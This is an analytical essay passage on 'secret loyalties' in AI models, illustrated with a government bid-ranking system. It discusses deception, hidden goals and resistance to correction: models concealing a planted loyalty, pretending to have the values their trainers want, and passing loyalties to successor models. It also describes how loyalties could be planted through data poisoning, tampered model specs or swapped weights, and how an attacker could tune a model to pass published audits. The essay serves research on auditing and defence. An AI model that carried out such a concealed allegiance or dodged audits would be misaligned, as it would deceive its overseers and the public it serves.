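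American buyers have a similar problem. Vought acknowledges that agencies often buy through resellers and integrators, and that less information is available the further a vendor is from the original developer. GSA's clause makes the main contractor responsible for its subcontractors. It relaxes the foreign-control rules for models whose data and code are public along with their weights, but not for those with only public weights. The clause does not apply when AI stays inside a contractor's own systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A consultant could therefore use a slanted model to help write a report the agency is paying for.

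People affected by an allegiance need to know that it exists and roughly which decisions it influences, and they need some chance of noticing when it has influenced a decision about them. Writing the allegiance down somewhere doesn't ensure this. The bid-ranker with a published preference for close contests would do well by this standard. A chatbot governed by "core socialist values" does only moderately well, and an unnamed model inside a tender assistant does no better than a secret loyalty.

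### Discount, contest or leave

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, whereas secret ones require technical solutions. The caution about overt loyalties is justified because all three remedies depend on people using what has been disclosed, by discounting the model's advice, contesting its allegiance or switching to another model.

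Discounting is the easiest to work out. Suppose a share *w* of government programmes succeed, and a loyal model praises every success but also praises failures with probability *b*. When it praises a programme, the chance that the programme really worked is

*w* / (*w* + *b*(1 − *w*)).

If half of all programmes work, and the model praises all of those and 80% of the failures, a programme it praises has a 56% chance of success. A reader who thinks the model is honest and praises only 10% of failures would put the chance at 91%, so disclosing the allegiance corrects a large mistake. But the informed reader started at 50% and has learned little from the praise. Knowing about the bias doesn't give them the honest assessment they wanted, and they can't adjust for facts the model leaves out.

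People may also make too little allowance for a bias that has been disclosed. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who were paid for high estimates. When the advisers disclosed this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, and ended up worse off than those who heard no disclosure. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, since a model has no conscience to ease, but its developer might feel that disclosure makes more bias acceptable.

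Contesting an allegiance sometimes works, and GSA's clause is the best evidence. The neutrality wording was public, several commenters objected, and within months most of it was gone. But the comments Will describes came largely from industry and procurement specialists, who know how to take part in a consultation. China's Measures also let users complain, but only about services that fail to comply, so a citizen could report a chatbot for showing too little patriotism but not for showing too much.

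Users can leave a model only if they have an alternative. A software company in Brazil that reads CrowdStrike's results can choose another coding model that afternoon. A user in Chengdu has 1,245 filed services to choose from, but all of them are subject to the same Article 4. Competition among them may lower prices and make the services more polite, but it doesn't give the user a choice of allegiance. The authorities can also block foreign services that would offer one. If a model decides a country's tax appeals, people who live there can leave it only by emigrating.

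The other half of the claim is too simple. Leaked papers and curious users, as well as technical work, have exposed hidden allegiances. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends management and procurement measures, such as buying from several vendors and restricting even executives' access to training. Overt loyalties need technical work too, since reading the *Interim Measures* could not have revealed the insecure code written for Tibetan customers. Disclosure mostly changes where the work starts, because an auditor who knows the principal can test for its influence directly instead of first guessing who the principal might be.

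Banerjee and Aarne worry least about ideological bias because it is easy to detect, but they still think it could do real harm if a country's officials and citizens all relied on a model biased towards the Chinese Communist Party. Easy detection is a good reason for an analyst in Washington to worry less, because that analyst can have the model replaced, but it is little comfort to someone who has always known about the bias and has no say over which model is used.

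### The citizen who can't do anything about it

Openness might seem worthless to such a citizen, and it could even be worse than secrecy. People don't flatter a master they don't know they have, as noted in the discussion of Pettit's theory. But once the law names faction X, a builder has reason to join it, donate to it and keep quiet about its failures.

An open preference may also do more damage to the contracts than a secret one, because it changes who bids. Suppose a rival firm spends 30,000 euros preparing each bid and earns 100,000 if it wins. Its bid is plainly the best a quarter of the time, nearly level with a faction firm's half the time, and plainly worse otherwise. Under an honest ranker, the firm wins half of the near-ties, so its overall chance is 50% and its expected earnings of 50,000 euros make bidding worthwhile. A secret tilt that lowers its share of near-ties by 10 percentage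 points reduces its overall chance to 45%, but it keeps bidding. If the law instead gives every near-tie to faction X, the firm's chance falls to 25% and its expected earnings to 25,000 euros, less than the cost of the bid, so it stops bidding. The ministry then also loses the firm's plainly superior bids, which would still have won under the secret tilt.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, since an open tilt of 10 points would leave the firm bidding too. But a secret preference has to stay small if it is to stay secret, and an open one doesn't. (The firm itself gains something from honesty, because it can stop spending money on contests it has little chance of winning. The public bears most of the loss.)

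One can argue more generally that open partisanship can be the worse form of domination. People usually hide an allegiance because courts, auditors or voters could punish them for it. A faction that can publish its preference without consequence may have no one to fear, which was Kant's point about superior power. The law will also support the declared loyalty, so an official who resists it breaks the procurement rules, whereas one who discovers a secret loyalty can report it as a breach of them. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario of an openly obedient executive branch, officials who object can only resign.

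This argument is right about which situation is more dangerous, but it doesn't show that secrecy is better. It compares a weak faction that has to hide with a strong one that doesn't, and most of the difference in danger comes from their strength. If the same general commanded the same army in both cases, soldiers and citizens would seem to gain little from not knowing the general's allegiance, beyond being spared some anxiety and flattery. They would lose any chance to prepare, to warn other countries or to find out how many of their neighbours object. Finding out about their neighbours matters because people who privately oppose a ruler often stay quiet until they learn that others do too, and a published allegiance at least gives them all the same thing to object to.

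Openness also helps a new government, which can repeal an allegiance clause in the procurement law on its first day. Even a citizen with no vote and no alternative benefits from knowing about the allegiance. For example, they can avoid asking a state-aligned model for legal advice about a protest.

A declared allegiance is therefore the lesser wrong when the principal's power is the same in both cases, chiefly because it removes the deception and gives reformers something specific to oppose. How much better it is depends on whether the country's courts and elections work. If they do, publishing the bid-ranker's preference would probably end it. If they don't, the faction would no longer need to hide the preference by limiting it to near-ties, and could start awarding its firms contracts they would plainly have lost.

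## How could a loyalty be trained into a model and passed to its successors?

A faction that still has to hide its preference could put it into a model through the training data, the documents and instructions that guide the model, or the weights themselves. Planting a simple behaviour in these ways is fairly easy, but nobody has publicly shown that they can produce a model that works out for itself how to serve a principal and keeps doing so for years.

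### Where a loyalty could enter

Poisoning public data requires the least access. Developers gather much of their pretraining text from the internet, so an outsider can publish something and hope that developers train on it. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the repositories, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. But an outsider can't know whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether the method could plant anything as precise as a sophisticated loyalty.

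Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, although users can tamper with their ratings of a model's answers if the developer trains on them. An insider can find out how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably check post-training data less carefully than public text, because they expect attacks to come from outside. For the bid-ranker, the obvious suspect would be an employee of the supplier who prepares the examples of well-judged bids.

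Someone could also introduce a loyalty through the constitution or model spec, which developers both publish and use in training. Secretly altering the training copy could influence everything the model learned from it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* recommends protecting such documents cryptographically so that nobody can change them unnoticed. A line in the system prompt is easier to add but also easier to find, as Grok's users showed in February 2025.

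An attacker with enough access could also change the weights directly. Crude changes make the model worse at its work, and the developer can spot the decline by comparing the model with saved copies. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone who trains a disloyal model elsewhere and swaps it for the approved one. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that leading AI companies could not reliably prevent such a swap. If a ministry runs its own copy of the bid-ranker, someone could likewise replace the file after the acceptance tests.

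### How much tampering it takes

Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights, as Lamerton and Roger summarise. So few documents would be hard to find by spot checks. A developer that collected a billion documents and read a million at random would have only a 22% chance of seeing any of the 250.

Reading the training data may not be enough to catch a planted loyalty. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that looks innocuous. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2026 Draganov and colleagues poisoned post-training data so subtly that an AI judge could not filter it out, even when told exactly how the attack worked.

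In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model against its bad behaviour can hide the backdoor instead of removing it.

Safety tools are vulnerable too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and answers.

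All these experiments planted simple traits or fixed behaviours, and a loyalty is harder to teach. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to teach a model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. With the same training set-up, they needed about 60,000 to teach a narrow loyalty, and the model still sometimes failed to show it when it should have. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. A broad loyalty would presumably be harder still, though a more capable model might need fewer examples.

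### Three conditions for a catastrophe

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. The model must acquire the loyalty the principal intended, conceal it from its developer and other overseers, and be both capable enough and in the right place to act on it.

| Condition | Narrow loyalty | Broad, strategic loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| The model acquires the intended loyalty | Shown in small models | Not shown |
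| The model conceals it | Shown against questioning and similar tests | Not shown |
| The model can act on it | Already true wherever officials follow a biased model's advice | Partly true, since AI now does much of the work of building new models |

The evidence on concealment comes mainly from Lamerton and Roger's small models, whose loyalties auditors could rarely detect by questioning. A strategic loyalty would be harder to hide because the model would have to plan, and developers can read much of its written reasoning and deny it any unmonitored channel. Banerjee compares this to a spy permanently wired to a brain scanner while a team watches the screen. Banerjee and Aarne judged in their 2026 report that models did not yet have the awareness and agency to scheme for somebody else. However, Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary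 models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. Banerjee considers concealment the least certain of the three conditions, but doesn't expect the difficulty of concealment to hold attackers back for long.

Banerjee names three abilities, any one of which might be enough to meet the third condition: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. This standard is high because Banerjee is thinking of catastrophes such as coups. The bid-ranker meets a much lower standard because officials already follow its rankings.

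### The attacker's alignment problem

Banerjee thinks models already understand a principal's goals well enough to serve them, or soon will. The greater risk for an attacker is that training teaches the model something other than the intended loyalty. In one experiment Banerjee cites, models trained only on examples of insecure code then endorsed violence and asserted that AI should enslave humans, behavior that would keep anyone from buying a faction's bid-ranking model.

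Banerjee doubts that such accidents will stop attackers, partly because of Lamerton and Roger's models, but this slightly overestimates attackers. A less carefully trained version of those models also favoured other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly politicians whose politics were similar to the intended principal's. Even the best models were less reliable in conversations unlike their training data. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could close that gap, which is plausible, but nobody has published a demonstration.

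People can also easily mistake a liking for a loyalty. A model that ranks bids and has a favourable view of faction X might describe X's firms warmly and give them an extra point here and there. It wouldn't suppress this bias during an audit, or draft next year's tender rules to suit X when nobody had mentioned X. To do those things, it would have to treat X's success as a goal and plan for it.

Such a goal raises questions that a fixed behaviour doesn't. If faction X splits into two parties that each claim to be the real one, the bid-ranker could favour both, the founder's half, or the half that now runs the ministry. The essay on schemer motivations lists similar questions, such as whether a loyal model should obey the principal's orders or do what it judges best for the principal, and whether it should follow the principal's present views or the ones held when the loyalty was trained in.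 An attacker can't test the answers if they depend on events that haven't happened yet. If the model is meant to take new orders, it also needs a way to recognise who is giving them, and an impostor might fool it.

The more powerful the model, the more harm a failed attempt can do. An attacker who wrongly believed that the loyalty had taken hold might hand control of a country to a system with a different hidden goal, and both the attacker and the public would lose. The essay predicts that many attackers would still accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover in exchange for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. If so, the difficulty of alignment will make some attacks fail but won't deter people from trying them.

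### Why later training may erase a loyalty

Each stage of training adjusts the same weights, so a later stage can remove what an earlier one put in. Banerjee imagines a year-long training run in which an attacker plants a loyalty in month nine. The developer's ordinary training in months ten to twelve might erase it without anyone knowing it was there. Planting the loyalty at the very end would avoid this, but companies keep updating their models after release, so no stage is reliably the last.

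Hubinger and colleagues' result, which seems to favour the attacker, concerned backdoors that wait for a trigger. If ordinary training never includes the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears, so there is nothing to correct. A loyalty that affects many tasks is more exposed to correction. Each time honest staff mark down an answer that favours faction X, they weaken the bias, even if they think the answer is a simple mistake.

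Banerjee concludes that a loyalty has to be *incorrigible* to last, meaning that the model resists attempts to change it, for instance by pretending to have the values its trainers want. The attacker would have to instil this resistance too, and it might then stop faction X from correcting its own model if the model had the wrong idea of X's interests. Lamerton and Roger's main results don't include a test of whether their narrow loyalties survive further training, and there is no such test for a broad loyalty, since nobody has publicly built one.

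### Loyalties that nobody planted

The essay on schemer motivations suggests several ways in which a loyalty could arise by accident. "Advance the interests of the chief executive" is a simple goal for a model that already has information about which company made it, so training may produce that goal more easily than a complicated one. Training may also reward loyalty. If the people who grade a model's answers tend to prefer those that suit the company, helping the company tends to earn high grades, and the model may keep doing it when nobody is grading. Pretraining text also describes many people and fictional characters who are loyal to whoever created them, and a model may take on the same trait.

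These explanations are still mostly speculation. The Kingo experiment gives the first some support, but a preference for a maker is much weaker than a goal that the model pursues across its work.

A reader of the essay described how a secret loyalty could arise without anyone training it into a model. A chief executive discovers that a model has hidden goals of its own and makes a deal with it instead of reporting it. The model would then in effect be secretly loyal to the executive for as long as the deal held.

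### Passing a loyalty to the next model

An attacker would normally have to plant a loyalty again each time the developer replaced the model. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI systems that build their own successors could pass the loyalty from each generation to the next, so that the chief executive's first order might be the only human step. A log of the instructions people give to the AI systems doing this research could therefore be the best chance of noticing the loyalty.

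A loyal model could influence its successor by writing some of the training data, filtering the rest, or grading the successor's answers during post-training. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) already do all of these jobs at leading companies. They worry mainly about misaligned agents with goals of their own, which could also sabotage the tests meant to catch a flawed successor. A loyal agent would have the same opportunities. Given Cloud and colleagues' result, it may also be possible for a model to pass on some of its preferences through ordinary-looking data without planning to, so an accidental loyalty might spread from model to model without any person or model intending it.

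Forethought describes a variant in which the loyalty lies dormant in every copy of a model. A company insider introduces a password, and copies that encounter it pass it to the copies they work with. Eventually most of the company's AI workforce serves the insider and can tamper with the next model.

Inheritance has a weakness, though, because each generation has to solve the attacker's alignment problem again. If a generation passes on the intended loyalty with probability *s*, and the handovers are independent, the chance that the loyalty survives *n* of them is

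*s*^*n*.

If a loyalty has a 90% chance of surviving each handover, it has a 59% chance of surviving five and a 35% chance of surviving ten. These figures may underestimate the attacker's chances, since a loyal model could examine its successor and try again, and later generations should be better at passing the loyalty on. But small errors could also accumulate until the tenth generation works hard for a version of faction X's interests that X wouldn't recognise.

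### How close is AI to building its successors?

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude already writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the result, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

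Post-training matters most for inheritance, and AI is getting good at it quickly. A benchmark called PostTrainBench gives an AI agent a small base model and measures how much the agent can improve it. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% the following March, compared with 51.1% for human teams. By August 2026 an agent had reached 44.7%, Import AI (2026) reported. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague prompt.

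AI is much worse at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which recent models had to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar exercise without internet access, and none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method. Models also struggle with ordinary research work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

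These failures are only partly reassuring, because a loyal model only needs a role in applying an existing training method, and models already have that role. But there is no known way to pass on a broad loyalty, and finding one is the kind of research problem that AI still does badly. The model might also fail without realising. Owen and Bye answer their own question in their subtitle with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and a model that overrates its own results would be a poor judge of whether its successor had turned out loyal.

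The situation could change soon. In November 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it likely that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They roughly mean the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even the forecaster among them who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

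They changed their minds largely because of an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR thinks that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and the argument for 2027 would be much weaker at the low end.

Other evidence from METR supports the same conclusion but doesn't establish a date. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot measured this 1.8-fold speed-up on only one task, making a training script run faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities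 relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Epoch's results and the forecast are compatible, because AI that achieves 15% of a human advance in October 2026 might achieve all of it a year later. PostTrainBench scores more than quadrupled in about a year. Forethought expects poisoning attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, and Banerjee expects attackers to wait until roughly then. That could happen next year if Lifland and colleagues are right. If it happens several years later, developers will have more time to secure their training systems, though a narrow loyalty in a bid-ranker is feasible either way.

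People may still be approving every new model when that happens, but their approval could be a weaker safeguard than it is now. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They also cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. How alarming that is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. If AI systems write the training data, run the tests and summarise the results, the person who approves a new bid-ranker will know little about whom it serves unless they can check independently.

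## Can questioning and testing show whom a model serves?

The simplest independent check is a *black-box audit*, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The ministry gives the bid-ranker sample tenders, examines the rankings, and asks it whether it favours anyone. A ministry can do this on a finished product with little help from the supplier. The audit will usually catch a loyalty that often affects the rankings, but it is much less likely to catch one that rarely affects them or shifts them only slightly.

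### Why good conduct is weak evidence

A clean test should reduce suspicion only to the extent that a disloyal model would probably have failed it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. In terms of odds,

odds after the tests = odds before × P(clean results, if disloyal) / P(clean results, if honest).

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that the bid-ranker has a secret loyalty, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the loyalty, if it exists, is active in 1 of every 100,000 situations, and that the tests resemble the system's ordinary work. A disloyal model would then pass all of 1,000 tests with probability 0.99999^1000, or about 99%, while an honest model would certainly pass them all. A perfect score therefore multiplies the odds of disloyalty by 0.99, which lowers the official's estimate from 5% to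 about 4.95%.

It would take about 165,000 clean tests to bring the figure down to 1%. A model that handles a million requests a year would act on its loyalty about ten times, which may be enough to do serious harm if one of those requests concerns the contract for a national hospital system.

The starting figure of 5% is only an illustration, but multiplying any starting figure by 0.99 barely changes it. How often the loyalty is active matters far more. If it were active in 1 of every 100 situations, a disloyal model would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

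The conditions under which the auditor tests the model also matter a great deal. Suppose the auditor has correctly guessed the activation condition and includes it in every test, and a disloyal model reveals itself in 70% of such tests. Three clean results would then lower the estimated probability that the model is disloyal from 5% to about 0.14%. A few tests that include the activation condition are more useful than 100,000 that don't, so most of an auditor's work is finding out what that condition is.

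### Counting close calls

For the bid-ranker, the right circumstances are near-ties, and the auditor has to count them. The earlier estimate of about 200 cases assumed a tilt of 10 percentage points. Detecting a smaller tilt would take far more cases.

Suppose a national government adopts the system and sees 2,000 near-ties a year between one of the faction's firms and a rival. The tilt is small and raises the faction's share of first places from 50% to 55%. If officials always take the top-ranked bid, the faction's firms gain 100 extra contracts a year. The number of near-ties that an auditor needs in order to detect this is roughly

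*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The honest share, *p*₀, is 0.50, and the tilted share, *p*₁, is 0.55. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest system, counting tilts in either direction, *z*₁ is 1.96. If the auditor wants an 80% chance of catching a real tilt, *z*₂ is 0.84. The formula then gives about 780 near-ties, or nearly five months of tenders, by which time the tilt will have moved about 39 contracts.

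This assumes that the auditor already suspects the right faction. An auditor who tests 500 suspects at the 5% level would expect to accuse about 25 of them by chance if the system were honest. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of suspects. This makes each test much stricter, raising *z*₁ to 3.89, and the auditor then needs about 2,200 near-ties for each suspect.

| Suspects | Near-ties needed for each | Near-ties needed in total |
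|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 25 | 1,540 | 39,000 |
| 500 | 2,200 | 1.1 million |
| 2,000 | 2,550 | 5.1 million |

The second column rises slowly, but the third makes a broad search difficult, because near-ties that involve faction X's firms provide no evidence about a loyalty to faction Y. If the country's 2,000 near-ties a year were spread evenly over 500 suspects, each suspect would have four a year, and the audit would take more than 500 years. An auditor with no particular suspect can't wait for real tenders to accumulate and will have to write artificial ones.

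A count also shows only that the model's decisions favor the faction's firms, not why. Even if nobody planted a loyalty, those firms might win more than half of the contests that look like near-ties to an outsider, because they write clearer bids or have better safety records, which the criteria reward.

### Questioning models with a known loyalty

Auditors usually can't tell how good their methods are, because they don't know which models are disloyal. Lamerton and Roger avoided this problem by auditing models in which they had planted a loyalty themselves. They used Qwen-2.5, an openly available model from Alibaba, in three sizes: 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The planted loyalty, described earlier, led each model to encourage a certain politician's extreme supporters. At all three sizes, it appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met its activation condition and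 in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not.

The audits covered five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing the politician's name and the activation condition. At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting the model to reveal whom it served. They asked it directly. They wrote the opening words of a confession for the model to continue, in its answer in one method and in what looked like its private notes in another. They dropped the chat format and had the model continue a text about itself. They also let it write both the questions and the answers in a conversation about itself. Each method produced 30 answers per model per level.

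| What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Also that models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the activation condition, but not the principal | 0% |
| The principal, but not the activation condition | 3.3% to 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% to 16.7% |

The ranges are for the three model sizes, with all five methods combined. At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 answers revealed the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the principal, direct questions worked best, but they still usually failed. They succeeded 10% of the time on the smallest and largest models and 17% of the time on the middle one.

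Knowing the principal was thus more useful than knowing the activation condition, probably because the condition itself involved helping one particular politician. An auditor who knew that the loyalty involved extremists, but not which politician they supported, would have had to guess the name.

### False confessions and misleading baselines

A model can also confess to a loyalty it doesn't have. Language models tend to go along with leading questions, and a model told it has a secret master may invent the details. Lamerton and Roger therefore counted an answer only if it correctly named the politician, the activation condition and the behaviour. The AI judge that first marked the answers still flagged 106 across all the models and levels, of which they confirmed only 71 by hand. A real auditor doesn't know the correct answers in advance, so if a ministry asks its bid-ranker whether it secretly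 serves faction X, a yes is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence that it does.

The second part of the study used Petri, an automated auditing agent from Anthropic. Petri plays a user in a conversation with the audited model, then scores the conversation on qualities such as how concerning it is. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level. At the first four levels, the disloyal models' scores were hard to tell apart from those of the original Qwen models. In an earlier write-up based on fewer conversations, Lamerton and Roger report that the disloyal models usually looked more benign than the originals. They think this is because the models had also learned when to refuse.

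Even giving Petri both the principal and the activation condition didn't settle whether a model had a secret loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger did this and read the transcripts themselves, they found loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the three disloyal models, but also loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest *original* model, which nobody had trained to be loyal to anyone. Small models are often easy to talk into helping with harmful requests, whoever benefits, so testers who don't compare a model with its original version can mistake weak safeguards for loyalty.

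### Looking at the training data instead

One check, having another AI model read the training data, worked much better. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 conversations from the data and asked it to rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. The models trained on these diluted mixtures were still disloyal, and questioning them worked even less well than before.

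So a person who read a handful of flagged conversations would have found a model giving practical guidance for political violence, and there is no innocent reason for such a conversation to be in the data. This is the study's most encouraging result, but it depends on the loyalty being so blatant. The training data for a disloyal bid-ranker might contain thousands of ordinary evaluations in which faction firms score half a point too high, none of which would look wrong on its own. Lamerton and Roger warn that poisoning as subtle as that in the experiments described earlier could evade this kind of monitoring entirely. A ministry that buys a finished system may also never see the training data.

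### How far the results reach

The samples were small. When none of 30 answers reveals a loyalty, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. For example, Lamerton and Roger's first write-up, with ten answers for each method, found that direct questions never worked at any level, but their second, with 30 answers, found that direct questions were the best method once the principal was known. The AI judge that measured how often the loyalty appeared was reasonably accurate, agreeing with hand labels on 45 of 50 conversations. All five errors were false alarms, so the 70% figure is probably slightly too high.

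The loyalties were also less reliable in unfamiliar conversations, and the versions trained on diluted data hardly ever showed theirs in tests with Petri. It is unclear whether a better-made loyalty would be easier or harder to detect. A loyalty that acts dependably is more useful to its principal, but an auditor who recreates the right circumstances will also trigger it more dependably. Lamerton and Roger suggest that loyalties in more capable models may be easier to detect for this reason. But a more capable model may also be better at judging when to hold back. Nobody has tested either idea on a model anywhere near the current frontier.

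Finally, the study covered only black-box methods. White-box methods, which researchers have tried on collections of deliberately flawed models such as AuditBench, may do better.

### Can auditors list the possible principals?

If the principal's name is so useful, an auditor could check the suspects one by one. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that defenders don't have this advantage with ordinary backdoors. A backdoor's trigger could be almost anything, but only a limited number of states, companies and individuals might plausibly plant a loyalty.

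For the most powerful general-purpose models, a rough first list of the people a model might secretly serve would have about 25 names: senior officials in hostile states, senior officials at home and in allied countries who might misuse a loyal system, and the heads of the leading AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to the training process would lengthen the list to roughly 500 to 2,000 names, which is still short enough to write down.

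Checking names takes many conversations, however, because the auditor has to test each suspect under each plausible activation condition. With 20 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, 25 suspects require 10,000 conversations and 2,000 suspects require 800,000. Lamerton and Roger consider brute-force search impractical for even a moderately broad set of suspects and conditions, and recommend starting with the most likely threats. This seems too pessimistic for 25 names, since an agent like Petri can hold 10,000 conversations by itself. But in their own experiment, Petri's scores sometimes missed a difference that people found only by reading the transcripts, and reading 10,000 transcripts is a lot of work.

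The conditions that could activate a loyalty are also harder to list than the principals it might serve. A loyalty triggered by a password won't show in any of those conversations unless the auditor happens to type the password, and four words picked at random from a list of 2,000 can make 16 trillion passwords. Some tools search for hidden triggers without guessing them. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for outputs that an unusually small change to the input can produce. Such a tool might find a short phrase that sends any bid to the top of the ranking. But *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a broad loyalty, which relies on the model's own judgement, has no such shortcut to find.

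The list of 25 also contains the wrong people for most governments. It suits someone who fears a military coup or a foreign takeover, but a ministry that buys school meals has more reason to worry about the governing party, the largest bidders and their owners, the supplier of the system and the officials who chose it. The ministry would have to write its own list, and some of the people best placed to write it would belong on it. An accidental loyalty, such as one learned from decades of contract awards, may favour a group that nobody thought to include.

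### Swapping the names

A *matched control* repeats a test with one thing changed. To check for loyalty to a politician, the auditor runs the same conversations with other politicians' names and sees whether the model's behaviour changes. This distinguishes loyalty from general bad behaviour, which was common in the smallest original Qwen model.

Lamerton and Roger tried swapping names on their middle-sized model, using four other politicians. When the auditor knew everything, the questions drew out the loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the true principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the true principal from the rest. When the auditor knew the principal but not the activation condition, the Petri results showed no meaningful difference. Swapping names can therefore confirm a well-developed suspicion, but in this test it did little to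 help the auditor form one.

The method suits a bid-ranker better, because the activation condition is easier to guess. The auditor takes two nearly equal bids, puts the faction firm's name on one and a rival's on the other, and has the system rank them. The auditor then swaps the names and runs the system again. An honest system that always gives the same answer to the same documents will prefer the same bid both times, so each firm comes first once. If the system is tilted so that the faction's firm wins 55% of near-ties instead of 50%, that firm will come first both times in about 10% of pairs and once in the other 90%. Testing sixteen pairs would give the auditor about an 80% chance of seeing the tilt at least once, compared with the 780 near-ties needed when the auditor can only watch.

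Real language models can give different answers to the same question, and changing a firm's name may affect a ranking for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The auditor would therefore need more than 16 pairs, and would have to try many other firms' names to learn how often swapping in an unrelated name changes the result. Even so, this is probably the most useful test a ministry can run for a steady bias, and it needs only some old tenders and permission to alter them.

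An auditor can also pose as the principal, in case the model drops its usual constraints for whoever it serves. The auditor could write to the bid-ranker as the leader of faction X and ask to see a rival's sealed bid, then make the same request as the leader of faction Y. If only X gets the document, the ministry has a serious problem. If both do, the system is too deferential or badly secured, but it isn't partisan.

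An auditor who poses as the principal will miss any loyalty that doesn't involve taking orders. The models in Lamerton and Roger's study responded to the politician's extreme supporters, so an auditor who posed as the politician would probably have seen nothing unusual. The study's AI judge had instructions to reject confessions in which a model claimed to obey the politician's direct orders, because the models had not been trained to do so. Posing as the principal also fails if the principal has agreed on a password with whoever trained the model.

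### An attacker who knows the tests

All of these tests are public, so a competent attacker can run them first. Someone who plants a loyalty in the bid-ranker could ask it the standard questions, swap the names, pose as the faction's leader, and keep adjusting the model until it passes. The faction could stay off the ministry's list by acting through firms that nobody connects with it. The bias could also depend on an innocent-looking trait that the faction's firms share, in which case swapping the names would not reveal it.

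By Bayes' rule, passing a test does not make a model more likely to be loyal if a disloyal model would be certain to pass it too. A careful attacker can prepare a model for published tests, so passing them is weak evidence that no such attacker has given it a secret loyalty, however many tests there are. Passing is better evidence against loyalties planted by a careless attacker and against those that arose by accident, since nobody will have prepared a model to hide an accidental loyalty from an audit.

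The attacker's preparations have drawbacks, though. In each extra situation where the model has to behave honestly, the principal gets nothing. The attacker also needs a way to check that the loyalty has taken hold, and an auditor might be able to detect it the same way. Auditors can keep some of their tests secret and change them each year. They can also plant loyalties in their own models and find out which tests catch them, as Lamerton and Roger did.

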